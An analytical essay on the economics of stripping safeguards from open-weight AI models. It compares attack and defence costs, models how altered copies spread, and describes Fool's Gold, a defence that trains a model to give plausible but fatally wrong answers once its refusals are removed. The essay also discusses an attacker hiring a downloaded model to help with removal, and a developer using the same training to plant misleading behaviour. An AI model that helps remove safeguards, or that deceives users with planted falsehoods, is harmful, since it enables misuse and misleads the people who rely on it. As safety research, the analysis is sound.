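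Some attack methods lowered the model's accuracy by up to 91%, while fine-tuning largely preserved it in one set of tests. A method's success rate had no apparent connection with how much accuracy was lost, and using a more capable model didn't reduce the loss.

Unlike the need for skill, this loss of performance affects everyone who uses the altered copy, for as long as they use it. But an attacker can try several methods and keep the least damaging, so the 91% is weak evidence of how much a careful attacker would lose. Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3 did no worse than the original on science questions.

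### Legal exposure

A model's licence may allow people to alter it. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2's standard open-source MIT licence lets anyone download and fine-tune the weights. GLM-5.3's licence is nearly the same apart from one clause with a $10 billion threshold, according to noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026). With models like these, the legal risk probably comes mostly from how people use the altered copy.

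In principle, the risk of a penalty raises an attacker's expected cost by the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A 1% chance of a $50,000 fine would add $500. No study seems to have measured either number for people who remove safeguards. The risk probably matters most to those with a known address and something to lose, such as a company that wants to sell a modified model. Someone planning a serious attack already faces the penalty for that attack, and altering a model adds little to it.

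### Checking the answers

An attacker can often test a computer exploit on their own machine in minutes, but a mistake in chemistry or biology may not show up until somebody has spent weeks and a lot of money following the instructions. Everyone who acts on a model's answers has to spend this time and money, and do so again for each new answer. An attacker could publish a verified procedure for others to use, but those people would then not need the model.

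Checking answers also takes work in computer security when there are many of them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* describes the case of a cheap model that suggests more possible flaws, fewer of which are real. Using such a model saves money at the start but may create more work later.

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, designed Fool's Gold to make attackers work harder to check a model's answers, not to stop them from removing its refusals. The defence trains the model so that, once someone removes them, its answers to dangerous requests look right but often contain a critical error, and nothing marks the wrong ones.

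He compares the idea to honeywords, fake passwords that a website stores beside the real ones so that a thief can't tell which to use. When a thief tries a fake, the website also gets an alert. Downloaded weights send nothing back to the developer, so Fool's Gold can only mislead the attacker.

### How Fool's Gold works

The developer first collects answers to dangerous requests from a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. The model itself then changes one critical element of each answer, such as a quantity or the order of the steps, while keeping the tone, format and length the same.

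During training, the developer simulates the removal of refusals and teaches the model to give the falsified answers in that state. The model also learns to keep refusing in its normal state and to answer harmless questions as before. In a second stage, the developer samples new answers from the stripped model, has another model judge them, and trains the stripped model to prefer fatally flawed answers to usable ones.

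Russinovich tested the principle with a harmless marker phrase in place of the false answers. When he trained Qwen3-14B under the simulated attack, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of the model's answers at release and in 99.98% after a real attack. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% of answers at release and in 0.14% after the attack.

He then applied the full defence to eight models and removed the refusals from each. These are the shares of answers to dangerous requests that contained a fatal flaw:

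| Model, after removal of refusals | No defence | Fool's Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 20.2% |

All but the last passed the 40% minimum that Russinovich had set in advance. The undefended version of gpt-oss-20b was wrong almost half the time, so an attacker may have a lot of checking to do even without a defence.

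The wrong answers look convincing. StrongREJECT, the automated judge in TamperBench and in Zloczower and colleagues' tests, gave the defended models scores within 0.18 of the undefended models' scores in 14 of 16 comparisons. So the harmfulness scores in those tests also reflect how useful an answer appears rather than whether it is right.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, labelled an answer fatally flawed if the procedure would fail and a layperson wouldn't know why. An expert who reviewed a sample agreed with about 86% of those labels but also found flaws in many answers that GPT-4.1 had passed. Correcting for the expert's stricter standard roughly halves the defence's estimated effect.

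### What checking costs the attacker

Suppose an attacker tests one answer after another until one works, and each test costs c. If a share s of the answers is free of fatal flaws and the attempts are independent, the expected cost is

c / s.

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Fool's Gold reduces s from 81.4% to 10.1% for Qwen3-14B, so the expected cost rises about eightfold, from 1.2c to 9.9c. For Qwen3.5-27B, it rises only from about 1.1c to 2c. If each test costs $5,000, the defense adds about $43,000 to the attacker's expected cost for Qwen3-14B and $4,400 for Qwen3.5-27B.

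The attempts aren't fully independent. For 54 of 74 questions, all four answers that Russinovich sampled from Qwen3-14B were fatally flawed, whereas independent attempts would give about 48 such questions. Some questions would therefore take many more tests than the formula implies. The formula also counts every answer without a fatal flaw as complete, but some aren't.

An attacker may do better by using many answers at once. With 64 answers per question, Russinovich could reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the questions on Qwen3-14B but 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B, which he calls an important failure of the defence. (Each figure comes from only 24 questions.)

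In a related test on Qwen3-14B, an attacker who couldn't check individual details obtained complete, correct procedures for 4.2% of questions. An attacker who could check every detail obtained them for 41.7%, about ten times as many. Russinovich doesn't estimate the dollar cost of checking, which will vary a lot with the subject.

Information from other sources weakens the defence. In one test, such information cut the share of flawed answers on Qwen3-14B from 83.4% to 29.5%, even though nobody had verified it first. The defence also fails if the developer has already published a clean version of the same model, so it suits only new releases. It doesn't stop someone from tricking the unaltered model into answering, because the false answers appear only after the weights are changed.

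Even so, this defence divides the work more in the developer's favour than most of the others do. The developer trains the model once, which took about 30 hours for gemma-4-31B. Every attacker then has to check answers for as long as they use the model, even if they downloaded a copy that somebody else had stripped of its safeguards.

### Harm to honest users

Some people remove a model's refusals for harmless reasons, for instance because it refuses legitimate chemistry questions, and others download an altered copy without knowing its history. Fool's Gold would give both groups confident false answers. These answers also extend to requests for step-by-step instructions on subjects other than the weapons-related ones in the training data.

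Some of the damage affects people who never alter the model. When asked about ordinary laboratory procedures, the defended gpt-oss-20b, with its refusals still in place, gave a specific wrong value about five percentage points more often than the original. Most of the other models changed little.

A procedure that fails can still hurt the person following it or somebody nearby. Russinovich reviewed a sample of answers and judged that 6.9% of those from defended models might make the procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

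Russinovich has not released any defended model, and writes that a developer who did would have to warn users that altered copies may produce falsehoods. Attackers would see the warning too, but that need not defeat the purpose, since an attacker who knows that most answers are wrong still doesn't know which ones. A bigger worry, which Russinovich acknowledges, is that a dishonest developer could use the same training to plant misleading behaviour for other purposes.

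### The cheapest route sets the price

An attacker doesn't have to use the method that a developer has made harder. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found in 2026 that safeguards built to withstand fine-tuning still break easily under attacks that take fewer resources and involve no training.

An attacker can also use another developer's model. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow the model to help develop exploits. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious actors. Strengthening the safeguards of a similar model does little to stop attackers who can use one of these instead.

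The effective price of misuse is therefore the lowest total over all routes and all models that are good enough for the attacker's purpose:

effective price = minimum of (removal + running the model + checking its answers).

Here is an example with invented prices, in which a new defence makes fine-tuning Model A ten times as expensive:

| Route | Total price before | Total price after |
|---|---|---|
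| Model A, by fine-tuning | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Model A, without training | $900 | $900 |
| Model B, with weaker safeguards | $400 | $400 |
| Lowest price | $400 | $400 |

The defence changes nothing for an attacker who can use Model B, or for one who needs Model A and was therefore already going to pay $900. If the developer made both routes to Model A ten times as expensive, an attacker who needs Model A would pay $9,000, but one who can use Model B would still pay $400.

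Attackers can't avoid a cost in this way if it arises on every route. If checking the answers cost another $2,000 with either model, the lowest price would rise to $2,400. But no single developer can impose such a cost on people who use other developers' models. Fool's Gold makes checking the answers more expensive for one model and one kind of attack.

A great deal depends on whether Model B is good enough for what the attacker wants to do. AISI estimates that a long attempt at a simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far through the attack, so an attacker who needs the later steps gains nothing from its low price. The $1.19 figure may be the relevant one for an attacker with simpler aims.

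### Hardware and AI assistance

Better hardware makes every compute-heavy method of removing safeguards cheaper for any attacker. Epoch AI found that the performance buyers of AI chips got per dollar doubled about every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025. However, Epoch used purchase prices and theoretical peak speeds, and someone removing safeguards is more likely to rent chips.

Chip rental prices have not followed the same path. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median advertised price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. Part of the rise for the newest chips reflects better chips entering that group, but demand has also been intense. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers competing to pay $14 an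 hour for a single recent Nvidia chip.

The rental price of computing makes some difference to the GLM-5.3 figures. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, the 2,200 GPU hours Anthropic used would cost about $6,000 instead of $4,400, and the 600 hours it estimates for an experienced team would cost about $1,640 instead of $1,200. An attacker who waited for prices to fall in 2026 might have paid more.

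AI assistance lowers the cost of skilled labor. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes GLM-5.2 as designed for coding and long-running jobs, and much of the work of altering a model is programming and repeated testing. An attacker could delegate some of that work to a downloaded model, without a provider monitoring it. No published study seems to have measured how much this saves. The nearest evidence comes from a different task, in which GLM-5.3-Flash built a working chain of exploits with only 20 minutes of a person's attention. If the saving is similar for removing safeguards, wages may soon be a small part of the attacker's costs.

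### Protection after release

Released weights keep the protection they had on release day. A website, by contrast, can make its password hashes slower to compute every year, as bcrypt's adjustable setting allows. After a theft, users can also change their passwords, which makes most of the stolen hashes useless.

Meanwhile the price of an attack falls. Suppose removal costs P₀ on release day and the price halves every h years. After t years, it is

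P₀ × 2^(−t/h).

A defence that makes removal ten times as expensive has lost its effect on the price when 2^(t/h) = 10, which gives

t = h × log₂10 ≈ 3.3h.

If the price of removing safeguards halved every year (a rate invented for illustration), a defence that raised it from $2,000 to $20,000 at release would leave it at $10,000 after one year, $5,000 after two and $2,500 after three. After about three years and four months, the price would be $2,000, the same as for an undefended model on release day. An undefended model would by then cost $200 to attack, so the defence would still multiply the price by ten, but an attacker with $2,000 could now afford it.

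A hundredfold increase would last only twice as long as a tenfold one, about six years and eight months. Each further tenfold increase adds another 3.3 halving times.

If the price of removing safeguards fell only as fast as Epoch's measure of chip performance improves, a tenfold increase in that price would take about 5.6 years to disappear, or between 4.7 and 7.6 years given Epoch's margin of error. High GPU rental prices could extend that period. New removal methods can shorten it abruptly, and it ends as soon as someone publishes a good copy of the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic expects experience alone to reduce the GPU hours needed, by an amount equivalent to more than three years of hardware progress at Epoch's rate.

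The advantage can also run out because attackers switch to a newer model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and the weights of GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking, on 25 August. Even if a defence could have protected GLM-5.2 for years, it would have mattered to the most ambitious hackers for only ten weeks, because they would then have switched to GLM-5.3.

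## Does the password curve hold for model weights?

The password curve combines two relationships. Raising a hash's setting increases the computation each guess takes by a known amount, and attackers open fewer accounts when each guess takes more computation. For open-weight models, researchers have measured how much effort various defences add to removing safeguards, but nobody seems to have measured how many people a given amount of effort would stop.

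### What the defences achieved

This table compares the main cases with an upgrade to a stronger password hash:

| Case | Defender's outlay | Attacker's outlay | Measured by | Did the protection last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon2 password hash | 2,048 MiB of memory per login instead of 46 | 44.5 times as much per guess | Tippe and Berner | Yes, though hashing gets cheaper |
| TAR | 48,000 simulated attack steps and about 10 points of general ability | 500 steps or fewer in the best attacks | Tamirisa and colleagues; Qi and colleagues; Rosati and colleagues | Only against some attacks |
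| Booster | 1.9 hours of safety training instead of 0.5 | About twice as many training examples | Huang and colleagues; Zloczower and colleagues | No |
| Filtered training data | Under 1% of training computation | Roughly $50 to $200 of computing, plus suitable text | O'Brien and colleagues; Maiwald and colleagues | For 10,000 steps in the original tests, less in some others |
| SpecDef | Under 15 seconds of computing | Training a model 4 to 10 times as large | Rosati and colleagues | Not against an informed attacker |
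| DLR-Lock | Up to 15 points on a knowledge test | 3 to 40 times as much on the largest model | Sakamoto and colleagues | Unknown outside the developers' tests |
| GLM-5.3's refusals | Unpublished | $4,400, or $1,200 with experience | Fasano and colleagues | For days |
| gpt-oss-120b | Worst-case tests before release | Not measured | Wallace and colleagues | OpenAI assumed it wouldn't |

None of the model rows gives both the defender's and the attacker's costs in dollars, so the table can't show how much protection a dollar buys. Most rows also cover only one setting of a defence, which isn't enough to draw a curve.

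Where researchers tested a defense at several settings, as with TAR and SpecDef, protection tended to grow much more slowly than the setting. A model developer may therefore get diminishing returns from trying to make safeguards harder to remove, even before accounting for how attackers respond.

### One file instead of many accounts

The password curve slopes because a stolen file contains millions of accounts whose passwords vary in strength. Making each guess more expensive protects only the accounts that the thief could otherwise just barely afford to crack.

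A released model is a single target, because every download contains the same weights. If removing the safeguards costs $5,000, only attackers with at least that much can get the fully altered model. For any one attacker, the graph of success against price is therefore close to a step, with the drop where the price exceeds their budget. The step isn't perfectly sharp in practice because a safeguard can weaken gradually, so an attacker who can't afford to remove it completely may still get a model that sometimes complies.

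The password curve slopes because accounts vary while the attacker's budget is fixed. Attackers on model weights all face the same target, so the curve slopes only if there are many of them with unequal budgets. The outcome then depends on whether they share their results.

### Each attacker works alone

Suppose N people want the altered model, all of them can pay some low price c₀, and the fraction who can pay a higher price c is

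(c₀/c)^a.

The exponent a describes how unequal the budgets are. A small a means that many of these people have far more money than the rest. If each has to do the work alone, the number who succeed is

N·(c₀/c)^a.

This has the same form as the fixed-budget password curve, with a in place of the exponent for password popularity. Each tenfold increase in price cuts the number of successful attackers by the same factor, so each added dollar stops fewer people than the last. A tenfold increase would leave 61% of them if a were 0.2166, the figure for Yahoo! passwords, and 10% if a were 1.

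Nobody knows the real value of a. Wealth and company size roughly follow a power law at the top, so the formula is no more than a reasonable guess for budgets.

Counting successful attackers may also overstate how much the defence reduces harm. A higher price stops the poorest attackers first, and they may be the least dangerous. If the few who remain could do most of the damage, harm falls more slowly than the number of successful attackers.

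### One attacker publishes the result

Now suppose that anyone who succeeds puts the altered model online. The other people who wanted it can download it, whatever their budgets. If each of the N attackers independently has a chance p of being able to pay, the chance that at least one altered copy appears is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The following figures are invented. There are 1,000 attackers, everyone can pay $100, and a is 1:

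| Price of removal | Attackers who can pay | Expected successes, working alone | Chance of a public copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | Almost 100% |
| $10,000 | 1% | 10 | Almost 100% |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| $1 million | 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| $10 million | 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

Raising the price of removing safeguards from $100 to $10,000 stops 990 of the 1,000 attackers if each works alone. It stops almost none if those who succeed publish the modified weights, because about ten can still pay and the rest need only one public copy. Raising the price to $100,000 then reduces the chance of a public copy by 37 percentage points, and raising it to $1 million reduces it by another 54. Beyond that, returns diminish again because little risk remains.

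The chance starts to fall quickly around the price at which only one attacker is expected to succeed, which is

c₀·N^(1/a).

In the example, this price is $100,000. It would be about $3,200 if the exponent a were 2, and $100 million if a were 0.5. If attackers' budgets were as unequal as the popularity of Yahoo! passwords, it would be about $7 quadrillion, far more than the world produces in a year. A developer who doesn't know a can't tell whether a given increase in cost will achieve a great deal or nothing.

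If this account is right, popular models are harder to protect because more people want altered versions. When a = 1, removal has to cost ten times as much to give the same protection against ten times as many attackers. The number of attackers also grows over time. If 1,000 new people took an interest each year and removal still cost $1 million, the chance that someone had published an altered copy would rise from 9.5% after one year to 39% after five.

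In Blocki and colleagues' model, a rational password thief makes just as many guesses over a range of price increases, because every guess is still profitable. Raising the price of removing a model's safeguards can also make no difference over some range, but because somebody else can still pay to remove them.

### Copy protection

Film and record companies had the same problem with copy protection. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital works, including file-sharing networks and discs copied for friends. They assumed that a few users of any widely distributed work will get a version they can copy, that people will copy whatever interests them, and that fast connections link those people.

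On these assumptions, copy protection has to stop everyone, because a single unprotected copy can supply everyone else. Ed Felten's blog post *DarkNet* (2002) calls this "break once, infringe anywhere" and says that independent security experts had agreed on it for a few years.

When a password file is salted, cracking one hash doesn't help with the next. A developer would gain little by imitating this with a differently locked copy of a model for each user. A method for unlocking one copy wouldn't work on another, but whoever unlocked their own copy would have a file that anybody could run.

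Biddle and colleagues also considered marking each customer's copy so that the police could trace a leak. They warned that customers who compare several copies can damage the marks, and that distributing individual copies is expensive.

The effectiveness of protection depends on how easily copies spread. According to Biddle and colleagues, even sophisticated protection would be ineffective if every interested person could get a copy instantly, but protection that is easy to break can work well if people share only within "isolated small worlds". They gave no figures, but the invented example can illustrate the effect. If the 1,000 attackers are divided into 100 groups of ten who share only with one another, about 65% of them end up in a group with an altered copy at a price of $1,000, just under 10% at $10,000, and 1% at $100,000. Early price increases therefore reduce access much more than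 they do when everyone shares with everyone.

File size used to slow the spread of films. In 2002, people could easily share songs, but only very determined or price-sensitive users would download a film when renting one cost a few dollars. Somebody broke the encryption on DVDs soon after better compression and larger disks made films practical to share. The weights of GLM-5.3 take up about 320 gigabytes, which may limit how many people share altered copies today, but that obstacle is likely to shrink as it did for films.

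Protection can also make more people want to break it. A locked song is less useful than a pirated one, so Biddle and colleagues expected that sellers might earn more by leaving songs unprotected. A model that nobody can fine-tune is likewise less useful to the law firm and the university. Somebody with no harmful purpose might unlock it for them, and people with harmful purposes could then use the unlocked copy.

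According to *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's security textbook, the fight over copy protection had essentially ended by 2010. Power in music and film had passed from companies like EMI and Universal to companies like Apple, Spotify and Netflix. Biddle and colleagues had advised sellers to compete on convenience and low cost rather than on security, and streaming services do this. The closest equivalent in AI is hosted access, which does not protect the safeguards in weights that people already have.

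### How many people publish

People who alter models publish them in large numbers. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with deliberately weakened safeguards on one large model-sharing site, published by at least 1,055 producers between January 2024 and early March 2026. About 61% of the producers published only one model. Other users repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, mostly into compressed formats that run on ordinary computers.

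These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the candidates and some entries may contain the same weights. The count also leaves out anyone who altered a model but didn't release it, so it can't show what fraction of successful attackers publish.

If only one in ten publishes a copy, p in the formula falls to a tenth of its value. In the invented example, the chance of a public copy at $10,000 would fall from almost 100% to 63%, the same drop a tenfold price increase would cause. Discouraging publication could therefore be as effective as a much stronger safeguard.

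A rough calculation can avoid this unknown by using the 1,055 producers, because all of them published. If all of them tried to alter the same model and a is 1, removal would have to become about 10,000 times as expensive to reduce the chance of a public copy to 10%. That would raise the $1,200 estimate for GLM-5.3 to about $12 million. If only 100 of them tried, a thousandfold increase to $1.2 million would be enough. The highest estimate for DLR-Lock on the largest model tested is a fortyfold increase. On these guesses, a defence of that strength would leave a public copy almost certain.

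Richer attackers may be less willing to publish the models they alter. A hobbyist gains attention from a popular altered model, while a criminal group or an intelligence service has reasons to keep its version private. OpenAI's researchers, who had more money than almost any hobbyist, did not release their altered versions of gpt-oss. If a high price leaves only groups like these able to alter a model, the chance of a public copy falls faster than the formula implies. But there are exceptions: 10a Labs describe a commercial service that paid for an altered model, which other people then repackaged 73 times.

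Repackaging is more concentrated than production, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies. 10a Labs conclude that the supply would survive enforcement, since removing one original leaves copies under other accounts and on other sites. But Biddle and colleagues thought that file-sharing networks were vulnerable because a tiny fraction of users supplied most of the material. One of the three accounts, with 11% of the copies, has disappeared from the site since 10a Labs collected their data. Removing the other two might make new copies harder to find for a while, but it wouldn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

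It would also affect legitimate users. Felten objected that no neat line separates the darknet from the legitimate internet, because people use the same technology for legal and illegal purposes. Another of the three accounts held more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs counted only 364 of its repackaged copies as altered.

### Attackers who succeed or fail together

The formula for a public copy also assumes that attackers are independent, but they aren't, because they read the same papers and use the same software. Suppose success depends on one widely known method, which has a 1% chance of working on a new model. Then either all 1,000 attackers succeed or none do, and the chance of a public copy is 1% instead of almost 100%.

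Cooperation has the opposite effect. A hundred people with $1,000 each can pay $100,000 if they pool their money. They can also build on one another's partial results.

A new method may lower the cost of removing safeguards for everyone at once. If there is a 20% chance that somebody will publish a cheap method within a year, the chance that a copy of the model without safeguards becomes public is at least about 20%. Making the known methods more expensive can't reduce the risk below that level.

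### Which budget should a defence withstand?

In an online discussion, a commenter asked Rosati how large an attack a defence should withstand, and pointed out that a 2024 paper by Rosati had tested a single pass through 10,000 examples, a tiny effort compared with pre-training. The commenter thought a defence should withstand an attack costing at least $1 million, and perhaps much more, to stop open-source enthusiasts from unlocking models. For China or a large terrorist group, the commenter put the figure closer to 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch, but saw no promising way to stop attackers with that much money.

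A million dollars looks far too high for a typical enthusiast, given that Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals for $4,400. That figure makes more sense if enthusiasts publish their results, because a defence then has to withstand the richest of them or a group that pools its money.

The percentage gives very different sums for different models. For gpt-oss-120b, which used about $4.2 million of computing, it comes to between $42,000 and $420,000, which is less than the commenter's figure for enthusiasts. For a model that costs $300 million to train, it comes to $3 million to $30 million.

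Rosati agreed that the paper's attacks were "baby" sized and said that it was not written with any particular budget in mind. Rosati thought researchers still had to work out how a defence's strength relates to the budget needed to overcome it. Rosati accepted that these defences would make no difference to groups able to train their own model, but still thought it worthwhile to stop everyone who could not afford to.

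Rosati's example was a future in which a model costs billions or even trillions of dollars and governments can detect anyone training one from scratch. A defence that cost almost as much to break as a new model would to train would then be valuable. The argument depends on both conditions, because attackers could afford to train their own model if models were cheap, and a rich group could train a model unnoticed if governments couldn't detect it. In their February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or to distil one, which means training a new model to imitate the original.

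### Who responds to the price

A rational attacker removes an AI model's safeguards only if the result is worth more than the removal costs. This decision is simpler than a password thief's because the attacker makes one purchase instead of a long series of guesses, but it is also more uncertain. The thief in Blocki and colleagues' model can calculate when to stop, whereas someone attacking a new AI model doesn't know how many attempts it will take. A defence that looks expensive to break may therefore deter people even if it isn't. Blocki and colleagues also leave out competition between thieves, which can matter more for AI models because once somebody publishes a good altered copy, other attackers may not need to remove the safeguards themselves.

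Businesses that sell access to altered models probably come closest to the rational attacker. One service in 10a Labs' study charges $0.20 per million tokens that customers send to a model. At that rate, customers would have to send 22 billion tokens for the service to take in $4,400, the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals. If removal cost a hundred times as much, they would have to send 2.2 trillion, and that revenue would not cover any hardware. The company might well choose a model whose safeguards are easier to remove.

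Hobbyists often earn nothing from altered models, so time and skill may matter more to them than the price of computing. They seem to produce more when the work gets easier. After new software automated much of it in late 2025, the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to 338, and the number of producers from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The software made about 54% of the new models in early 2026, so it probably caused much of the rise, though better open-weight models may have contributed. The figures don't show whether making the work harder again would reduce output as much, because the producers have already learned how to do it.

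People who only use altered models respond to how easy the models are to install. In mid-2025, before the new software appeared, developers began publishing many more applications built on these models, while ready-to-run copies were becoming easier to get. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious. The difficulty of removing safeguards hardly affects the people who build these applications, because someone else has already removed them.

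A terrorist group may not weigh the price against a financial return. Like the fixed-budget attacker, it is unaffected by a higher price until the price exceeds its budget, which stops it completely unless a copy with the safeguards removed is already public.

States respond least to a higher cost of removing safeguards, because they can afford any price in the table and some can train a comparable model themselves. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' security analyses indicate that state-associated groups already use AI tools to assist their cyber operations.

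Research on protecting small internet-connected devices has found the same limit. *Security Without Detection* (2025) describes a defence that makes attackers do computing work for access. Even on pessimistic assumptions, an attack costs more than 100 times as much as the defence. According to the paper, that is enough to deter attackers who value the target at less than $10,000, but not states, whose marginal costs are close to zero.

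It also makes an exception for attacks that succeed in one go, because the defence works only if attackers have to keep spending resources. Removing a model's safeguards is much closer to that kind of attack, since the attacker spends them only once.
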